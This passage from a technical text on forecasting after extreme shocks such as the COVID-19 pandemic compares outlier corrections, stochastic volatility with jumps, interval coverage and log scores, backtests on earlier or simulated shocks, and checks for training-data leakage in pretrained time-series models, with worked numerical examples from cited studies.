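Giving the shock less weight when fitting the model doesn't change the value the forecast starts from. Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2024) compared two corrections that differ in whether they change this value, in the Statistics Norway paper *Getting Back on Track*. One treats the shock as an innovational outlier, an unusually large disturbance whose effects pass through the model's normal dynamics. The other treats it as an additive outlier, which affects only the observation itself, so the forecast starts from an estimate of what the value would have been without the shock.

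Their theory shows when the additive correction pays off. Suppose a series keeps a share a of its distance from its average each period, ordinary disturbances have variance σ², and additive outliers fill the last n observations. If θ is the size of the final outlier and the other coefficients are known, the expected squared errors one period ahead are

- additive correction: σ² × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ⁿ)
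- innovational correction: σ² + a²θ².

In the index example, where a is 0.8, σ is 2, θ is −16 and n is 1, the RMSE is 2.6 with the additive correction and 13.0 with the innovational one. A longer shock reduces the additive correction's advantage, because the estimate of the normal level becomes less certain. If a is close to 1, the additive correction is more accurate only when the final outlier is larger than √n standard deviations, or three for a nine-quarter shock.

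These results assume that the outlier is additive. If the fall to 84 was instead a disturbance that fades by a fifth each month, the additive forecast of 100 is 12.8 too high on average. Boug and colleagues suggest that innovational corrections may suit financial crises, wars and natural disasters, where recovery can be slow.

They tested the corrections on Norwegian household consumption, using a VAR with six quarterly lags and a long-run relationship between consumption, income and wealth. They treated the nine quarters from early 2020 to early 2022 as extreme. One set of forecasts started from the last extreme quarter, and another started one quarter later, when consumption had recovered. Both ran to the second quarter of 2024. The table gives the RMSE, converted from logarithms to approximate percentages.

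| Correction | Last observation extreme | Last observation normal |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Innovational | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| None | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The additive correction barely beat no correction when the data ended in the shock. Its large advantage appeared only after one normal quarter, when the other two models became less accurate. Their lags, which still contained extreme quarters followed by a sharp rebound, probably explain part of this.

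The additive correction also did best in simulations, with an RMSE of 0.034, compared with 0.041 for the innovational correction and 0.066 with no correction. But the simulated shocks were additive by construction. The Norwegian test is more informative about real data, although it covers only one recovery, with eight or nine quarters forecast from a single origin. The choice of quarters also used hindsight, because a forecaster in the spring of 2022 could not be sure that the next quarter would be normal.

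### Letting volatility vary over time

A model with stochastic volatility estimates a separate variance for each period, so it gives less weight to turbulent months without the forecaster having to list them. The usual version assumes that changes in volatility last, so its intervals can stay too wide for a long time after a brief shock.

In *Addressing COVID-19 outliers in BVARs with stochastic volatility*, Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) added temporary jumps in volatility. In any month, each series has a small chance of a disturbance 2 to 20 times its usual size, after which its volatility returns to its slowly changing level. Their preferred version also has fat tails, which allow more frequent but smaller outliers. They fitted the models to 16 monthly US series starting in March 1959.

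Before the pandemic, the estimated standard deviation of disturbances to annualized payroll employment growth was below 10 percentage points. With ordinary stochastic volatility, the estimate rose to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still around 20 in September. The preferred model's estimate reached about 90 in April, but the part it treated as lasting never rose above roughly 12.

The central forecasts depended less on the type of volatility, as long as the model allowed volatility to change. Using data through April, the constant-variance model forecast annualized payroll growth of −136% for May. The forecast was −17.8% with ordinary stochastic volatility and −20.1% with the preferred model.

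Carriero and colleagues also tried treating outliers as missing data, which changes the starting value too. They counted a value as an outlier if it was more than five times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) from the series median. A forecaster can apply a rule like this at every origin of a rolling test, whereas nobody in April 2020 could have known to drop exactly March to June.

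### Coverage and the log score

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. Coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals are or how far outcomes fall outside them, so intervals that are too wide to be useful can still have full coverage.

The log score, the log density used earlier in leave-future-out validation, takes the whole forecast distribution into account. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation σ,

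log score = −log(σ√(2π)) − z²/2, where z = (y − m)/σ.

The last term is 0.5 for an outcome one standard deviation from the mean, which is also its average when the forecast is correct. For an outcome ten standard deviations away, it is 50, as much as 100 typical outcomes combined. One such month can therefore outweigh more than eight years of monthly forecasts.

The effect appears in the log scores that Carriero and colleagues added up for one-month-ahead forecasts from 554 origins, January 1975 to February 2021. The table compares each model with ordinary stochastic volatility, and a positive number means the model did better. I calculated the middle column by subtracting their totals for July 2020 onwards from those for the whole pandemic period.

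| Model | All 554 origins | March–June 2020 | Other 550 origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility with jumps | +335 | +234 | +101 |
| Volatility with jumps and fat tails | +244 | +222 | +22 |
| Outliers treated as missing | −783 | −673 | −109 |
| Constant variance | −9,200 | −7,550 | −1,650 |

Four forecast origins in the pandemic's first months account for 70% of the lead of the model with jumps and 91% of the lead of the model that also has fat tails. Removing them shrinks these leads but doesn't change the order of the models. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, ordinary stochastic volatility scored best.

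The missing-data model performed so poorly because it excludes past outliers when estimating volatility and doesn't allow for new ones. Its intervals were often narrow, and it then assigned almost no probability to extreme outcomes.

The choice of score also affects which model is preferred. Carriero and colleagues prefer the version with fat tails based on the continuous ranked probability score, although the simpler model with jumps had better log scores. The continuous ranked probability score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome but reacts less to extremes than the log score does. By this measure, in forecasts from 1975 to 2017, the fat-tailed version was up to 15% better than ordinary stochastic volatility two years ahead, and its central forecasts were about equally accurate. Allowing for outliers therefore did little harm to forecasts in a test that excluded the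 pandemic.

### Evaluations with several years of later data

More recent evidence on the special treatments is mixed. Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*, tested 19 models on ten quarterly US series. The first forecast started from the last quarter of 2020 and the data ended in the third quarter of 2025, so every forecast used the pandemic's first year for training, and the test period excluded it.

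A model with Lenza and Primiceri's variance scaling did slightly worse than a similar model with constant variance. Its average log score was −16.19 against −15.94 one quarter ahead, and −18.76 against −17.80 a year ahead. The two models' point forecasts were equally accurate one quarter ahead, but a year ahead the scaled model's error was about 6% larger.

Replacing the normal distribution with a fat-tailed Student's t distribution helped more, improving the one-quarter-ahead score from −17.13 to −15.37 in another pair of constant-variance models. But the test contains only 19 quarters at that horizon and 16 at the longer one, so small differences are weak evidence.

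Freezing the coefficients at their pre-pandemic values also has risks as the sample grows. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) estimates how far output is from its sustainable level. Ignoring how unusual the pandemic was changed the estimates throughout the sample, including before 2020. Using coefficients estimated on data through 2019 left the earlier estimates almost unchanged but produced much larger fluctuations afterwards. The paper also warns that intervals based on pre-pandemic volatility would be too narrow if the increase in volatility persisted.

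### What six years of coverage can show

Interval coverage is hard to judge from a short test period. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, used coverage to choose a model for projecting US deaths from Alzheimer's disease with an infection also listed on the death certificate. They trained three models on data from 1999–2018, tested them on data from 2019–2024, and made projections to 2034.

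Miao and colleagues chose a Bayesian structural time series model, in which the level and slope of the trend can drift. Its 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage, compared with 50–75% for an ARIMA model and a log-linear trend. They warn that wide intervals contributed to this result and that high coverage does not imply accurate point forecasts. All three models forecast too many deaths on average.

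Six yearly outcomes for a single series can give an observed coverage of 83% or 100%, but not 95%. If the years were independent, an interval with a true coverage of 95% would contain all six outcomes 74% (0.95⁶) of the time, and one with a true coverage of 80% would contain them all 26% of the time. Finding all six outcomes inside the interval is statistically compatible with any true coverage above about 54%.

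The evidence is even weaker because the years are not independent. All the forecasts started from 2018, and the same pandemic affected most of the test years. In the extreme case, the outcomes are either all inside the intervals or all outside. Intervals with a true coverage of 60% would then contain every outcome 60% of the time. Adding more types of infection helps little if the pandemic affected them all.

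In another part of the study, Miao and colleagues fitted the same type of model to data through 2019 and forecast 53,513 deaths for 2020–2024. The actual number was 44,343, or 17% lower, and the forecast was too high in every year. The 95% intervals were wide enough to contain every yearly total, so checking coverage alone would not have revealed this consistent error.

The intervals became much wider over the projection period. For 2025, the model forecast 8,195 deaths, with an interval from 6,863 to 9,695, a width equal to 35% of the forecast. By 2034, the width ranged from 2.2 to 5.8 times the forecast across the series. Miao and colleagues describe the projections as exploratory and most informative for 2025–2027. The coverage test included no forecasts more than six years ahead, so it could not check the last four years of the projection.

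### Why the test period determines the best width

Wide intervals score better than narrow ones if the test data include a shock, but worse if the shock is removed. Suppose a model's point forecasts are unbiased and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 in years without a shock. The next table shows the expected loss for normally distributed forecasts with three different standard deviations. The loss is the negative of the log score, without the constant that all three share, so lower is better.

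| Forecast standard deviation | One normal year | One outcome of 10 | Five normal years and the shock | Six normal years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 13.2 | 17.3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 8.5 |

The widest forecast scores best when the test includes the shock, although it is four times too wide for every other year, and the narrowest scores best when the shock is left out. More generally, the best constant standard deviation is the RMSE over the test period. This is √(105/6) ≈ 4.2 with one outcome of 10 in six years, about 1.6 with one in sixty years, and 1 with none.

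Coverage can favor wide intervals in the same way. If a pandemic keeps outcomes three pre-pandemic standard deviations below the forecast for several years, ordinary 95% intervals miss all of them, while intervals twice as wide contain them. Neither result shows whether the extra width will suit the years ahead. A model whose spread can change over time, or whose distribution has fat tails, doesn't have to use one width for both pandemic and ordinary years.

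An interval check is more informative if it reports the following for normal and shock periods separately.

- The number of outcomes below, inside and above the intervals, because misses on one side suggest biased forecasts.
- The average width at each horizon, next to that of a benchmark.
- The log score for each period, so that readers can see whether a few dates decide the total.
- The number of separate shocks, as well as the number of forecasts.

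The interval score combines an interval's width and its misses in one number. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. In the Alzheimer's projection for 2025, the width contributes 2,832 to the score, and an outcome 100 deaths outside the interval would add 4,000. The penalty is proportional to the size of the miss, not its square, so an extreme outcome has less influence than it does on the log score of a normal forecast.

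## Testing on earlier shocks, simulated shocks and the recovery

When the only large shock comes at the very end of the data, a forecaster has no past forecasts made during a large shock to check against outcomes. The forecaster can instead test the model on an earlier shock to the same series, similar shocks to other series, a simulated shock, or the recovery once it arrives.

### Replaying an earlier shock

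1. List the earlier shocks with a rule that uses only data available at the time, such as any month in which the series moved more than five times its usual amount.
2. Cut the series at the same stage as today's. If today's data contain one month of the shock, keep one month of the old one, and cut every predictor where it would have ended at that date.
3. Fit and tune each model on what remains, treating the shock month as in the real forecast.
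4. Forecast every horizon, and record the errors with their signs, next to a benchmark's.
5. Repeat for each shock on the list. The sample size is the number of shocks, not the number of errors.

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, used data from the financial crisis to improve their forecasts of US GDP growth in the pandemic. At the end of April 2020 they had GDP up to the last quarter of 2019 and monthly indicators up to March. They recreated that position by ending the GDP data at the second quarter of 2008 and the indicators at September 2008. Industrial production fell 4.4% that month, compared with 5.6% in March 2020. They forecast the 20 quarters to mid-2013 with eleven versions of a regression that predicts quarterly growth from one monthly indicator.

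Industrial production was the best of six indicators. With it, the average forecast of the eleven versions had a mean absolute error 20% below that of an autoregressive model, compared with 2% to 11% below for the other five indicators. But the models generally underestimated the depth of the crisis and overestimated the speed of the recovery. Foroni and colleagues used revised data, which may have made the task easier than it was in 2008. They also reported no significance tests, because 20 quarters were too few.

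The models behaved at the start of the pandemic much as they had in the replay. Using industrial production as the indicator again gave the most realistic forecasts for the first quarter of 2020, but they were again too optimistic. Most versions forecast annualized growth of about −1.5%, while the first official figure was −4.8%. No version forecast a fall when employment was the indicator.

Foroni and colleagues then corrected each pandemic forecast by an amount similar to the model's error at the same stage of the financial crisis. Suppose a model had forecast −1% for the first quarter of the replay and the outcome was −2.2%. Adding that error of −1.2 points to a pandemic forecast of −1.5% gives −2.7%. The corrections brought the forecasts for the first quarter of 2020 closer to the outcome and implied a much slower recovery. Foroni and colleagues could not test the correction because they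 found no comparable crisis before 2008.

The correction probably made the later forecasts worse. Nearly all the uncorrected models based on industrial production predicted that GDP would return to its pre-pandemic level during 2021, and US GDP did so in the first half of that year. Their accuracy was partly luck, since they had failed to predict how deep the fall would be.

A Swiss forecast was wrong in a similar way. Kaufmann (2020), in *COVID-19 outbreak and beyond*, predicted GDP from the number of employees on short-time work. The model forecast the fall in GDP during the financial crisis quite precisely. After the pandemic shock, Swiss GDP returned to its pre-crisis level before the end of 2021, an outcome the model had placed only in the upper tail of its 95% interval. A model that forecasts an earlier banking crisis well may still be wrong about how fast an economy recovers from a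 shutdown.

### Borrowing shocks from other series

A correction based on one earlier crisis does not show how much such errors vary. Lin and Eck (2020), in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information*, average the effects of several shocks instead. Their method is for a forecaster who knows that a shock has just happened but has not yet seen its effect, for example when bad news about a company breaks after the stock market closes.

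1. Collect a donor pool of series that suffered a similar shock and whose next value is known.
2. For each donor, fit y_t = η + φy_{t−1} + θx_t + αD_t + ε_t, where x_t holds other predictors and D_t is 1 in the shock period and 0 otherwise. The coefficient α is the effect of the shock.
3. Average the estimates of α. The weights can be equal, favour the more precise estimates, or favour donors whose conditions resembled the present ones.
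4. Add the average to the ordinary forecast for the target series.

The method assumes that the date of the shock is known, that the shock adds a fixed amount to the series, and that the shock's effects in the donors and the target come from a common family of distributions. The donors must also be independent of the target series, so countries hit by the same pandemic would be poor donors for another country hit by it.

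In the simplest case, all the effects have the same mean μ and variance σ_α². Ignoring the shock adds μ² + σ_α² to the expected squared error. Adding the donors' average ᾱ leaves Var(ᾱ) + σ_α², so the gain is

μ² − Var(ᾱ).

Adjusting helps when the average effect is large compared with the uncertainty about it. The term σ_α² remains with or without the adjustment, because even a perfect estimate of the average would not be enough to predict how far the new shock will depart from it.

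Simulations by Lin and Eck fit this pattern. The average shock effect was about 52. Adjusted forecasts were clearly better when the effects had a standard deviation of 25 or less, but not reliably better at 50 or 100. Increasing the pool from 5 donors to 25 made decisions about whether to adjust the forecast more reliable, but didn't detectably improve accuracy.

They applied the method to the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips on 9 March 2020, after a weekend in which an oil price war began and several US states declared emergencies. The donors were five earlier shocks to the same share price. A leave-one-out check treats each donor in turn as the target and forecasts its effect from the other four. The table shows the results of a simple version of this check on the published estimates, in dollars.

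| Shock | Estimated effect | Average of the other four | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | −0.92 | −5.86 | 4.94 |
| September 2008, first | −7.06 | −4.33 | 2.74 |
| September 2008, second | −5.78 | −4.65 | 1.13 |
| September 2008, third | −6.40 | −4.49 | 1.90 |
| November 2014 | −4.21 | −5.04 | 0.83 |

Without adjustment, the forecast would miss by the whole effect of the shock. Adjusting helps in four cases out of five and lowers the root mean squared miss from 5.3 to 2.7. On 9 March 2020, the unadjusted forecast missed by $9.87 and the adjusted ones by $5.32 to $5.81, about twice the miss that the check suggested. The fall was by far the largest shock the share had suffered, so an average of smaller shocks underestimated it.

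A forecaster whose data already include the fall also needs the donors' errors from the months after their shocks. The natural extension is to forecast each donor from just after its shock, then average the signed errors separately for one month ahead, two months ahead and so on. The correction from the financial crisis used this method with a single donor.

### Inserting an artificial shock

If there are no comparable shocks, the forecaster can create one.

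1. Choose an origin in a calm part of the series.
2. Change the last training value or values by a chosen amount, and change the predictors to match. If sales fall by a fifth while customer visits stay normal, a model that uses visits receives a combination that may never occur.
3. Choose how much of the change persists, and alter the later outcomes accordingly.
4. Refit the models, forecast and score.
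5. Repeat from other origins and with other sizes, durations and rates of recovery.

Suppose a series averages 100 over 59 months, is 101 in month 60, and is 99, 102 and 100 in the next three months. An artificial fall of 20 lowers month 60 to 81. The last-value forecast for each of the next three months is then 81, and the historical-mean forecast is 99.7. If the fall is temporary, the outcomes are still 99, 102 and 100. If it is permanent, they become 79, 82 and 80.

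| Forecast | Mean absolute error, temporary fall | Mean absolute error, permanent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Last value, 81 | 19.3 | 1.3 |
| Historical mean, 99.7 | 1.1 | 19.3 |

As with the index that fell to 84, which forecast is more accurate depends on whether the fall lasts, and here the forecaster determined whether it did by choosing the later outcomes. If the fall fades gradually, the last value does better until roughly half of the fall has disappeared, and the historical mean does better after that.

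Even averaged over many simulations, the results depend on what share of the artificial falls the forecaster makes temporary. If that share is 80%, the historical mean will usually have the lower average error. Like the shock frequency discussed earlier, the share needs support from outside the test.

Simulated shocks are more useful for finding a model's faults than for choosing the best model. They can show that a model forecasts negative sales after a large fall, that its coefficients become explosive when refitted, or that its forecasts take two years to return to normal after a one-month outlier. A forecaster can fix or reject such a model without knowing how the current shock will end.

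### Waiting for the recovery

The most direct test is to save today's forecasts and score them when the outcomes arrive.

1. Save the forecasts of every candidate and a benchmark, with the date, the code and the data as they stood.
2. Keep one version of each model with its pre-shock coefficients, and refit another as new data come in.
3. Score the first months of the recovery separately from later ones.
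4. Compare the errors with those from before the shock at the same horizons.

The drawback is that the forecaster has to choose a model before the results are available. The results can still correct that choice, as the 2022–23 figures corrected the ranking of the Italian hip-replacement models.

A model that did well before a shock may do worse after it. Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, trained random forests on visits from December 2015 to February 2018. The models used the calendar and the numbers of residents and tourists, but not recent visit counts. The researchers excluded March 2020 to December 2021 and tested the models on 2022 without retraining. The table gives the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast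 and the outcome.

| Visits | March 2019–February 2020 | 2022 | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning shift | 9.0% | 14.9% | 65% |
| Afternoon shift | 10.3% | 15.8% | 54% |
| Night shift | 12.1% | 15.3% | 27% |
| Ages 15–54 | 8.9% | 12.3% | 37% |
| Ages 55–74 | 10.4% | 15.3% | 47% |
| Ages 75 and over | 14.2% | 19.9% | 40% |

Crisafulli and colleagues write that the night shift was an exception to the decline in accuracy, but their figures show that accuracy fell there too. Before the pandemic, the version in the table, which leaves out weather, was either the best or not statistically different from the best for every group, but in 2022 no set of inputs stood out.

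The pandemic may not have caused all of the increase in error. The first test came one to two years after the training data ended, and the 2022 test came four to five years after. Visits had been growing steadily before the pandemic, and a random forest cannot forecast above the highest value in its training data, so the models might have forecast too few visits even without the pandemic. The 2022 test also had no benchmark, because the study's standard time-series model needed data from the previous year, which was a pandemic year. Using the 2019 figure for the same week and weekday as a forecast would have shown whether 2022 was simply harder to forecast.

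Whatever the cause, planners relying on the error measured before the pandemic would have underestimated the error in 2022, and the models needed retraining.

### When the model has already seen the event

Replaying March 2020 does not fairly test a pretrained model whose training data include the pandemic, because ending the input series before the shock does not remove what the model has already learned about it.

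*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* reports that pretrained models regained their accuracy faster than classical ones after rapid shocks to New Zealand's economy. This encouraging result is hard to interpret because the pretrained models' training data may have covered those shocks.

*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) tested for this problem in nine pretrained models, which forecast the daily volatility of 50 stocks, currencies and futures at three horizons. Developers rarely publish when their training data end, but a model cannot have learned from data that appeared after its weights were saved. The check therefore has three steps.

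1. Split the targets at the date when the developers last changed the model's weights file.
2. On each side, subtract the average loss of four econometric models that use only the 1,000 days before each forecast. This allows for changes in how hard the market was to forecast.
3. Test whether the pretrained model's relative loss rises after the date. A rise would suggest that it had benefited from seeing the earlier data.

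None of the 27 tests, one for each combination of model and horizon, found a significant change. But the tests could have missed a real effect. Only 83 trading days followed the weights date of TimesFM 2.5, the newest model. The training data may also have ended long before the weights date, in which case the "before" period includes data that the model wasn't trained on.

One result could be a sign of leakage. When Brini split every model's targets at January 2024 instead, the one-day forecasts of Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 became significantly less accurate after the split, relative to those of the four econometric models. Brini discounts leakage because the timing of the change doesn't match the dates of the two models' weights. Chronos-Bolt's weights date from November 2024, but its loss of accuracy was concentrated earlier that year. Leakage would still produce that timing if its training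 data ended in 2023. However, its accuracy partly recovered in 2025, which is evidence against leakage, so the cause remains unclear.

The check cannot show whether the models were trained on data from the pandemic. Their weights date from February 2024 to October 2025, so every target from 2020 falls in the "before" period. Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest of the nine, had the lowest loss at all three horizons from March 2020 onwards. Before then, it was slightly behind a standard volatility regression at the one-month horizon. The model may forecast better in turbulent markets, or it may have learned about this period in training. Brini considers memorization unlikely because the model has fewer than a million parameters and the known training collections do not contain this measure of volatility. He accepts that other series in the training data could carry the information indirectly.

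**Leakage between series.** The same problem can arise in a model trained from scratch. Hewamalage and colleagues distinguish local models, fitted to one series, from global models, fitted jointly to many. With a global model, information about the future can come from another series. Suppose a retailer replays the start of the pandemic for one shop by cutting its data at February 2020, but leaves the other shops' data running to December. The model can then learn from the other shops how sales fell and recovered, much as the network in the stock-index experiment could learn from seven other indices. The retailer should cut every series at the same calendar date, including those used for scaling and tuning.

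Evaluators can test a pretrained model on shocks that came after its weights were fixed, or use a model whose training data stop at each forecast origin, as MACROCAST's do. Artificial shocks also help because their outcomes cannot be in the training data, although similar patterns may be.

**The modeller's hindsight.** A person who replays 2020 today knows that output fell sharply and rebounded fast, and can build that knowledge into the choice of model, predictors or outlier treatment without using any later data. In the ConocoPhillips study, for example, Lin and Eck knew the outcome when they tried treating the fall as two shocks, one to oil supply and one to demand, and added their separate effects. This cut the error to between $0.41 and $1.46. Adding the effects is plausible, but a forecaster on 8 March 2020 would have had to choose between adding and averaging them without knowing which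 would be more accurate.

A forecaster can limit hindsight by writing down the rules for choosing shocks, donors and corrections before looking at any errors, then applying them unchanged to every earlier shock. What the forecaster remembers can still influence the rules, so only forecasts saved before the outcome are free of hindsight.
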